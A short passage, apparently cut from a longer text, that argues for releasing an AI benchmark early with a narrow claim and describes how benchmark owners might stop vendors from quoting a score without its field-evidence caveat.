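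An owner who withheld a benchmark until a six-month field study was complete might publish results about models that many buyers had stopped using. Waiting could also leave defects in the benchmark that outside users would have found. Releasing the benchmark early with a narrow claim avoids both problems. The owner can then add field evidence one model at a time, which gradually supplies the several comparisons needed for the last row of the table.

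Early release lets a vendor quote the 70% and ignore the "None" listed under field evidence. An owner with private tasks could discourage this by running the hidden test only for laboratories that agree to print the intended claim next to the score, and by publishing the names of those that break the agreement. Owners whose tasks are all public can't withhold the test, so buyers would have to ask vendors for the statement themselves.
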